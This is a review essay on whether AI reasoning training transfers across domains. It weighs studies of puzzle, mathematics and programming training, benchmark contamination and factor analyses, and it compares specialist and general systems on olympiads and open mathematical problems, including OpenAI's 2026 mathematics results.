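Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters, separately on mathematics, science, knights and knaves, and a collection of 36 other puzzles. They used 5,000 problems of each kind and tested every model on all four kinds, but not on programming.

| Trained on | Change on MATH500 | Change on knights and knaves | Change on other puzzles |
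|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Almost any training improved mathematics, but only training on puzzles produced large gains on puzzles. If a shared reasoning skill were responsible for the gains, we would expect mathematics to help with puzzles about as much as puzzles helped with mathematics. It's also odd that questions about liars improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics problems did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining and far fewer of the puzzles, so any reinforcement learning could bring out mathematical ability it already had.

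They also tested whether practising puzzles first helps a model learn mathematics, which is close to the learning reading. A model trained only on mathematics scored 82.8% on MATH500, higher than in the experiment above, evidently because the test conditions differed. A model that practised knights and knaves first scored 82.9%, and one that practised the other puzzles first scored 79.7%. Liu and colleagues got a similar result with chess. After training on mathematics, their model scored 19.7% on the AIME if it had first been fine-tuned on chess and 21.3% if it had not. These are final scores, so puzzle practice could still have made early learning faster, as pretraining on English did for Codex.

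Other research supports the suspicion that puzzle training only brings out mathematical ability a model already has. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH500 rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards did little for models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families. Shao and colleagues trace much of the Qwen model's gain to its tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, which training of any kind seemed to strengthen. Xie and colleagues had rejected the same model for their experiment because it kept writing Python.

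If random rewards can raise a mathematics score by 21 points, a rise of similar size after puzzle training isn't good evidence of transfer. This objection is strongest against Yang's results and the gains of Li's base model, since both started from Qwen base models. It is a little weaker against Li's instruction-tuned model. Training on knights and knaves raised that model's MATH500 score by 4.2 points and training on logic grids raised it by only 0.4, whereas a general side effect of reinforcement learning should have helped in both cases. But these differences are small. Researchers could settle the question by training a model on the same puzzles with random rewards, but the puzzle studies don't report this comparison.

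The OLMo result holds up best here. Its first stage used no rewards, so random rewards can't explain that stage's result. The second stage used a model from a family in which random rewards had done little, although OLMo 3 is newer and might behave differently. Morishita's result also holds up, because that training used no rewards either.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is a separate problem. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B complete each MATH500 question from its first 60%. The model reproduced the rest exactly more than half the time, but it couldn't do this for a test published after its release. Its training data must have included many of the MATH500 questions, and probably their answers too. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have trained on before, and on these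 problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

This casts doubt on every MATH500 gain in a Qwen model, including Li's and Yang's. *Logic-RL* used competition problems from 2021 to 2024, which were nearly all online before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so its gains are doubtful for the same reason. *LogicPuzzleRL* doesn't name its starting model, so the risk of contamination is hard to judge. Contamination is less likely to explain the OLMo result. OlymMATH came out before OLMo 3, so its problems could have been in the training data, but the starting model got only 1.5% of its attempts right, and a model that had memorised the answers should have done far better. OLMo's training data is also public, so anyone can search it for the test problems.

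The remaining objection, which Yue and colleagues raised about reinforcement learning in general, is that training only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Xie, Wong, Li and Yang can't answer this with their main results because they mostly measured success on a single attempt. Maniparambil and colleagues measured success over 32 attempts and argue that their model became able to solve new problems.

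Their argument is reasonable, but 32 attempts per problem may be too few to support it. On the 16 problems that only the bonus model solved, it gave 24 correct answers in 512 attempts, or about one in 21. If the starting model could solve each of these problems once in 200 attempts on average, it would still usually fail all 32 attempts at a given problem. Yue and colleagues found that some base models overtook their trained versions only after many more than 32 attempts. Repeating the OLMo test with several hundred attempts per problem would show whether the gap closes.

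If training on puzzles only brings out mathematics that a model has already learned, the puzzle studies don't support the no-exposure reading. They still matter under the no-targeted-training reading, because a developer who added only puzzles after pretraining could be surprised by how well the model did mathematics. The studies make such a surprise plausible but can't confirm it, because developers had already deliberately trained the starting models on plenty of mathematics. Most of the studies found no reliable gain in programming.

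## Training on mathematics and testing on programming

Mathematics should be closer to programming than puzzles or chess are. Mathematics and programming both need exact, step-by-step work, and in Petty's experiments, adding code to the pretraining data improved arithmetic. If the link is close enough, training a model only on mathematics will also improve its programming. Several teams have tested this since 2025. Training on mathematics often improves programming, but the gain varies greatly with the starting model and the training method, and in one prominent experiment programming got worse.

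### An audit of open models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published models, many of which other teams had tuned to improve their reasoning. They used four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medical exam questions), and four of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions. The programming test was LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style problems.

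To compare models, they defined a *Transferability Index* (TI). For each test, they divided the change in score by the score before training. They then averaged these relative gains within each group and computed

TI = 100 × (average relative gain in another group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means the relative gain on the other group was half the relative gain on mathematics. A negative index means the model got worse on the other group. The table shows the calculation for a model that the team trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning.

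| Test | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 21% |
| **Mathematics, average** | | | **175.9%** |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 182% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 1% |
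| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 14% |
| **Little reasoning, average** | | | **51.6%** |

The index for tasks that need little reasoning is therefore 100 × 51.6 / 175.9, or 29.3.

In the audit, all nine models tuned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had a negative index on these tasks, while five of the six tuned by reinforcement learning had a positive one. The difference was much smaller on other reasoning tasks, where eight of the nine SFT models and all six reinforcement learning models had a positive index. Huan and colleagues concluded that the training method predicts transfer better than a model's size or family does.

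The index can be misleading, because a small gain on a test with a low starting score counts as a huge relative gain. In the table, CoQA alone accounts for almost nine tenths of the gain on tasks that need little reasoning. The planning test similarly distorts the index for other reasoning. The base model scored 10.7% on it, probably because it often failed to answer in the expected form, and all three versions trained on mathematics alone scored 65–69%. One SFT model got an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, nearly ten times that of the reinforcement learning model, mainly because it had improved so little at mathematics. Its programming had got worse. The LiveCodeBench scores are more useful than the index for judging whether mathematics helps with programming.

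### The same problems, two kinds of training

The models in the audit differ in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning to train one version, rewarding correct answers. Two others learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger Qwen model, one from long chains of thought and the other from short answers.

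| Test | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 10.9 points, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered it by 6 to 8 points. The SFT model with long reasoning was almost as good at mathematics as the reinforcement learning model, so getting better at mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee getting better at programming.

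Huan and colleagues think SFT changes too much of the model. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and so mostly adjusts what it already does, while SFT trains it to imitate solutions that may be unlike anything it would have written. To check this, they measured the KL divergence between each trained model and the base model, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. On MATH500, the divergence was 0.084 for the reinforcement learning model and 0.372 for the SFT model with short answers. On IFEval, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. The SFT models' internal activity had also moved further from the base model's.

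The models were also asked to write a resignation email, first repeating the request word for word. The reinforcement learning model did so. The SFT model with long reasoning began with its reasoning instead, which broke the instruction, and then kept returning to the same points for more than 3,000 tokens.

This example suggests that some of the apparent forgetting was a problem with how the model answered. A model that guessed on HaluEval's yes-or-no questions would get about half of them right, so a model that scored 2% probably didn't answer in the form the test expected. Alibaba's own finished version of Qwen3-14B shows the same pattern in Huan's results, scoring 5.5% on HaluEval when it wrote out its reasoning and 70.7% when it didn't.

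The finished version is also evidence against the explanation. Without written reasoning, its internal activity on mathematics and other reasoning differed more from the base model's than either SFT model's did. Yet it scored 51.8% on LiveCodeBench, more than twice as high as either SFT model. Alibaba had trained it on a much wider range of material. So a large change in a model doesn't necessarily harm its programming, and what the model learns presumably matters more than how much it changes.

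### Longer training on worked solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested whether the poor SFT results came from stopping training too early. They fine-tuned the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw a large gain in mathematics and little or no gain elsewhere, as Huan had. They then continued to eight passes. Scores on several other tests fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than they started.

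The model's answers became much longer early in training and then shortened, and its scores tended to be lowest when its answers were longest. It seems to have copied the length of the worked solutions before it learned to use the extra steps well. Huan's SFT models made only one and a half passes through their data, so the researchers may have tested them during this low-scoring phase.

Ren and colleagues also varied the training material:

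| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 |
| Mathematics, same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 |
| Mathematics, lower-quality solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| A number game, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| Programming, long reasoning | 60.3 | 66.9 |

Training on mathematics improved programming about 60% as much as training on programming did. Training on programming improved mathematics almost 90% as much as training on mathematics did. These percentages are rough because the programming examples came from a different dataset, but the two abilities are clearly linked in this model.

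The number game in the table teaches almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, since a player only combines given numbers to reach a target. But its worked solutions show a player trying something, checking it and starting again, and learning to do this raised the model's programming score by 6 points. Removing the reasoning from the mathematics solutions eliminated most of the programming gain, even though the mathematics stayed the same. So the model probably got better at programming by learning a way of working from the solutions rather than by learning mathematical facts.

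The transfer was much weaker in an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its AIME score rose from 12.0% to 47.7%, but its LiveCodeBench score rose only from 29.1% to 31.0%. Ren and colleagues think weaker models copy the style of long reasoning without learning to use it. The difference between the two models suggests that transfer increases as models become more capable, which would support the claim. But two models from one family are too few to establish a trend, and a third model, with 20 billion parameters but lower starting scores, gained 8 points.

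Huan's audit also included LIMO, an SFT model that improved at programming after training on very little mathematics. Its developers used just 817 mathematics problems with long solutions, according to *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In Huan's tests, LIMO scored 58.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 49.0% for its starting model, a 32-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. So few problems can hardly have taught it much new mathematics, and they seem mainly to have taught it to think for longer.

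Zhou and colleagues compared five ways of training on mathematics and reached a similar conclusion, though none of their eight general tests involved writing code. Fine-tuning on short solutions improved only two of the eight scores. Further pretraining on mathematical text improved six in one model and four in another. Training on LIMO's long solutions raised scores on science and logic questions by 10–12% in relative terms, and it made the model's answers much longer, even on subjects other than mathematics.

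These results show that SFT on mathematics can improve programming when the solutions are long and of good quality, the model is capable, and it is trained for long enough. Huan's result therefore reflects a particular training schedule more than SFT in general. However, Ren's longer training also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

### Different models, different results

Reinforcement learning isn't as reliable as Huan's experiment suggests, either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with the same mathematics data on Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. SFT made the Gemma model worse at everything outside mathematics. A Qwen model had written the worked solutions, which may have made them harder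 for a Gemma model to imitate. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics did less damage than SFT but brought only limited gains in other subjects.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by treating a model's answer as two steps, choosing an approach and then carrying it out. In their mathematical model, reinforcement learning removes the approaches that worked on fewer of the relevant training problems, and the rest keep their relative proportions. Suppose a model tries approach A on half of its attempts at a programming problem, B on 30% and C on 20%. If training on mathematics removes A, then B rises to 60% and C to 40%. If only B solves the problem, the success rate doubles, but if only A does, it falls to zero. The same training can therefore help with one programming problem and hurt with another, and it can improve one model's results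 while worsening those of a model that favors different approaches.

To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the base model used three approaches in 16 attempts, and the trained model used only one. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at that question. As in the OLMo experiment, these approaches may have been rare in the base model rather than new. The theory also assumes that training doesn't make the model better at carrying out an approach on a new problem, which is a strong simplification.

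### Better programming as a by-product

The best evidence that developers can improve a model's programming without intending to comes from Nvidia's *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to use reinforcement learning to train models on both mathematics and programming. Checking 1,024 mathematics answers took about 4 seconds, while running the tests on 1,024 programs took more than 9 minutes. They therefore trained on mathematics first, using about 49,000 problems, and found that this also improved the models' programming.

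| Model and test | Start | After mathematics | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, problems from August 2024 to February 2025 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 51.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, problems from February to May 2025 | 34.1 | 37.6 | 44.1 |
| 14 billion parameters, problems from August 2024 to February 2025 | 53.1 | 58.6 | 61.1 |
| 14 billion parameters, problems from February to May 2025 | 47.9 | 50.9 | 54.9 |

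The published scores are for LiveCodeBench. A slightly longer run of mathematics training brought the 14-billion-parameter model to 58.9 on the older problems. The newer problems are the better test because they appeared after the release of the starting models. Mathematics training raised scores on them by only 3 to 3.5 points across the two model sizes, about half as much as on the older problems. Huan and Ren used an earlier version of LiveCodeBench, whose problems predate the release of their starting model, so contamination may have inflated their gains too.

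The scores rose in every category of programming problem. The largest gains were in mathematical ones, such as counting and combinatorics, as one would expect if some of the gain came from mathematics that the programs needed. Problems about simulation, text and graphs benefited more from the later training on programming.

However, the models could already program before the mathematics training. Their developers had trained them to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that had practised both subjects. The mathematics training also taught the models to write longer answers, as puzzle training did, and the paper does not compare the mathematics training with training on random rewards. The result therefore fits only a weak form of the no-targeted-training reading, in which existing programming ability improves while developers work on something else.

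Chen and colleagues also found some support for the idea that training on mathematics helps a model learn programming. Training on programming led to a higher final score when they started from the model that had already trained on mathematics. That model had also received more training in total, so part of the advantage may come from the extra training rather than from the mathematics.

### Models that are good at both

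Comparing many models at once provides a different kind of evidence. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at programming, one general ability may lie behind both. Huan and colleagues published scores for 30 models, counting starting models and their trained versions separately. The correlation between these models' scores on MATH500, a mathematics test, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, is about 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none.

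Researchers use *factor analysis* to look for a hidden quantity behind such correlations. Suppose that across many models, mathematics and programming scores correlate at 0.72, mathematics and logic at 0.63, and programming and logic at 0.56. If a single factor is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their individual correlations with the factor. Writing these as m, p and l,

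m × p = 0.72

m × l = 0.63

p × l = 0.56

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives m² = 0.81. So m is 0.9, p is 0.8 and l is 0.7, and the factor accounts for 81% of the variation in mathematics scores, 64% in programming and 49% in logic. A single factor can often fit three positive correlations, so researchers need more tests to find out whether one factor is enough.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They found a strong general factor, on which larger models tended to score higher. They left open whether this factor represents intelligence or achievement (what a model has learned from its data). Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a single dimension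 captured about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. Within each family of models, scores on this dimension rose steadily with the computation used in training.

That last finding shows why a common factor isn't evidence of transfer. Suppose practice at mathematics never helps with programming, or the reverse, but developers with more computing power train their models on more of both. If computing power correlates at 0.9 with mathematics scores and 0.8 with programming scores, the two scores will correlate at 0.72, as in the example above. The common factor would then be computing power. Training data can have the same effect, since a developer who collects good mathematics problems probably collects good programming problems too.

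Across the 30 models in Huan's results, those that are better at mathematics tend to be better at programming. This correlation does not mean that training a model on mathematics will improve its programming. SFT on mathematics made one of the models much better at mathematics but worse at programming.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, replaces the single factor with a more detailed profile. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the researchers rated tasks on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. They then worked out how demanding a task each model could handle on each dimension. In a simplified example, a model that can handle reasoning demands up to level 3 should solve a programming problem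 that needs level 2, if it has the necessary knowledge, and fail one that needs level 4.

The researchers found that these profiles predicted success on unfamiliar tasks, and that a model's pattern of strengths varied with its size, family and method of reasoning. They also found that many benchmarks measure abilities other than the ones they are supposed to. Part of the correlation between mathematics and programming may therefore exist because the tests require similar abilities. A profile is more informative than one overall score, but it can't show which part of the training produced a model's abilities.

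### How far checkable problems generalise

Solutions to mathematics and programming problems are both easy to check automatically, so transfer between the two fields is a relatively weak test of generality. People who follow AI disagree about how far training on such problems will improve abilities that are harder to check.

In Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize*, written in early 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a chain of thought suits language models because it lets them handle a problem in small pieces and keep intermediate results in the text. He also thinks the training teaches a model to spend more computation on harder problems, which would be useful in almost any subject. He expected reasoning models to become superhuman at checkable tasks within about three years, and to beat ordinary models in many areas that are not necessarily checkable, though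 at a higher cost.

Ren's number game supports Lambert's argument, since a way of working carried over even though the content was almost irrelevant. Lambert's own examples are less convincing. He cites OpenAI's work on safety, in which reasoning models handled unfamiliar safety problems well, but OpenAI had trained those models on safety, using another language model to judge their answers. He also cites DeepSeek-R1's high rankings in creative writing and humour. As Lambert says, these models were also learning other things in post-training, so their reasoning training may not fully explain the results.

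Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, treats the matter as unsettled in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. She asks where else developers can grade answers to hard problems automatically, and how far progress on those problems will carry over to other work. She points out that a problem can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. For example, finding out whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance takes a laboratory. Conversely, a program can easily check whether a poem fits a required form, even though the task has no single right answer.

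Toner thinks there is clearly some spillover, because noticing a mistake or breaking a problem into parts is useful in many subjects. But she finds it hard to tell how much of a new product's ability comes from spillover, since companies say so little about their training. OpenAI's Deep Research, for example, is good at searching the web. OpenAI trained it on browsing tasks as well as on mathematics and code, and Toner couldn't tell how much of the browsing training it had needed.

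Her best guess is close to the learning reading. She expects developers to find automatic checks for a small share of the tasks people want AI to do. She also expects training on those tasks to generalise well enough that a few hundred or thousand examples will produce excellent results in many other areas. She can't predict how broad each area will be. One set of examples might teach a model to be a personal assistant, or developers might need separate sets for booking a flight, scheduling a meeting and summarising the day ahead.

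## General-purpose models against specialist systems

Until about 2024, the AI systems that did best in programming contests and mathematical olympiads were built specifically for them. General models have since overtaken those specialists, and in 2026 they also began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The claim predicts something like this, since a good enough general reasoner should catch up with specialists in their own fields. But developers may still have trained a general model more on mathematics and programming than on anything else, so how far these results support the claim depends largely on that training.

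### A specialist programmer and its successor

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialist model with a general one from the same company. The specialist, o1-ioi, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI developed it from o1, its first reasoning model, by continuing reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. The company also trained it to write better C++ and use the contest's submission format.

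OpenAI's researchers also designed a strategy for choosing which programs to submit. An IOI problem consists of subtasks that earn points separately, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. The strategy worked like this:

1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether an input obeyed the rules of the subtask. The researchers kept 256 inputs that had each passed at least 75% of the checks.
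3. The researchers ran all the programs on these inputs and grouped together those that always gave the same output. Correct programs have to agree with each other, while wrong ones often go wrong in different ways.
4. A formula scored each group, using a learned estimate of quality and penalties for failed tests. The researchers tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
5. The system submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask, and stopped working on a subtask once it was solved.

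They also tested the models on simulated contests from Codeforces, where a higher rating means a stronger competitor:

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training | 808 | 11 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, without the strategy | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 98 |
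| o3, an early version | 2724 | 99.8 |

The extra training in programming added 134 points to o1's rating, and choosing among the programs added another 407. Most of that second gain came from discarding programs that failed the public tests.

At the IOI itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have earned 156 on average. The model could often write a good enough program but couldn't reliably identify which one to submit. When it was later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

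OpenAI gave o3, its next reasoning model, far more reinforcement learning and no strategy designed for programming contests. On the same six problems, o3 scored 395.64 with the usual 50 submissions. The researchers gave it each problem whole, collected 1,024 answers, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. People still chose this selection rule, but it isn't specific to programming.

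o3 had also learned to do some of the checking that people had designed for o1-ioi. For problems where an answer is hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. In GPS, people had to write down which operators were useful for which differences. Reinforcement learning gave o3 some comparable knowledge about how to work on a programming problem, without anyone writing it down.

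These results don't show that o3 became good at programming without training in it. OpenAI had already trained o1 to write and run code, and the paper credits o3's results to still more reinforcement learning. It doesn't report how many of the training problems involved programming. If many did, o3 would have had many chances to learn to catch mistakes by writing a second program.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of generality from the effect of more training. With similar training, the specialist o1-ioi outscored o1 by 541 points. o3 overtook o1-ioi after much more training, and the researchers didn't try the hand-made strategy on o3 or give o1-ioi as much computation. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that benefit from more computation usually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field in the end. o3 fits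 that pattern, but one way to use more computation is to train on more programming problems, so Sutton's lesson doesn't imply that programming ability develops without them.

There is better evidence that o3's skill extended beyond programming contests. It beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, again without a specialised strategy. The gain is at most transfer from one kind of programming to another, and o3 may also have been trained on software repair.

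### Olympiad mathematics with and without Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was a more extreme specialist. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. DeepMind used a language model to translate a huge collection of mathematics problems into Lean. AlphaProof then practised proving or disproving the translated statements, using a form of reinforcement learning based on AlphaZero's.

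In 2024 DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof continued to train on variations of them while it looked for proofs. It solved three, as Scientific American also reports, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system for geometry solved a fourth. Together the two systems scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have nine hours.

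A year later, OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tools, and had about as much time as the students. According to *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, three former medallists graded its answers, and it produced no solution to the sixth problem. A version of Google's general model, Gemini, reached the same score, and the olympiad's own coordinators graded it.

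The two years had different problems, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the change in method is clearer. AlphaProof relied on people to translate the problems and on a program to check its steps. The 2025 models needed neither, and they could also write an email or a Python program. Later in 2025, OpenAI also reported a gold-level score at the IOI from general reasoning models that it said it hadn't trained for that contest.

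Google said it had trained this version of Gemini with extra data on problem solving and theorem proving, and had given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. This preparation was less specialised than AlphaProof's training, but it still included targeted training in mathematics.

### The unit distance problem

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and skilled teenagers can find them in a few hours. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that had been open for nearly 80 years. The conjecture concerned how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 unit apart, a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946.

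Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. One can do better by picking a longer distance on the grid and then shrinking the whole grid until that distance equals 1. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. That gives about 8n pairs. Numbers with more such sums do better still, and the best choices give about

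n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, but the model proved that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least

n^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement is tiny for ordinary numbers of points, since n^0.014 is only about 1.2 when n is a million, but it grows without limit. Mathematicians have known since 1984 that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(4/3), so the exact answer is still open.

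The grid construction can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that contain many more differences of length 1. It used tools from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Specialists knew these tools well, but the connection with plane geometry surprised them.

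Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, in which the Fields medallist Tim Gowers calls the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, gave a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem. The mathematicians' checking establishes that the conjecture is false, but they couldn't confirm from the proof how OpenAI had trained the model.

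OpenAI says the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model, rather than a system "trained specifically for mathematics". It also says it didn't build in a way to search through proof strategies or target the model at this problem. The model solved the problem during a test on a collection of Erdős's problems. The announcement doesn't give the size of the collection or the number of failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

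People had reason to be careful after October 2025, when an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that it had only found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about. The disproof in the unit distance problem is much less likely to have come from an existing paper. Noga Alon, a leading expert, believes that everyone working in the field had thought about the problem, and specialists would probably have noticed a published disproof.

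Even so, the model needed a great deal of mathematical knowledge, including the theory of class field towers, which the proof uses. The proof is therefore impressive evidence that the model can reason with mathematical knowledge, but it doesn't support the claim that general reasoning would produce mathematical ability without exposure to mathematics.

### The October 2026 release

OpenAI then published many more results. In August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company describing the model behind the solution as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".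 On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced hundreds of further results from the same model.

News reports count these results differently. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts it released into 372 "result families". Each family is roughly one open problem, and several manuscripts may deal with different parts of it. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) gives 377 results. Most of the figures below come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

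| | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI gave the model | About 4,000 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Problems they address | 372 |
| Problems that OpenAI claims to have fully solved | 63%, or about 234 |
| Problems with only special cases solved | 27%, or about 100 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | About 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn by 7 October | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised by 7 October | 14 |

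The 42% probably counts one main result per manuscript, which would mean that more than half of the manuscripts had no complete computer check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that the figure refers to the main results. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* says that OpenAI had formalised 300 results, which is 42% of 722.

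The 372 problems are about 9% of those that OpenAI posed. The model's success rate may be somewhat higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, but the model probably still failed on thousands. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the failures too, according to Infobae. They would show whether the model fails mainly on certain kinds of problem, which would help judge how general its ability is.

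The model doesn't seem to have relied on an elaborate search for each problem. OpenAI says that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the problems ended in a counterexample, so the model wasn't mostly trying cases until one disproved a conjecture.

### How much of the release has held up

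OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a single sign error. The error undermined an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's roundup *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some only to clarify a statement or update a citation. Such errors can spread because the manuscripts rely on each other. One claimed proof, that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release.

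In late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. That is a small share of 722, but mathematicians have had time to read only some of the papers. Sutherland expects most to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the group has not endorsed the results.

A Lean proof removes most doubt about the logic, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the whole release. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a related fault in the earlier Navier–Stokes work, whose Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the Lean version probably did solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics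 does not add up*.

The result that mathematicians have examined most closely is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann Hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a purported proof of a weaker statement, that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved such a bound for any fixed number below 1.

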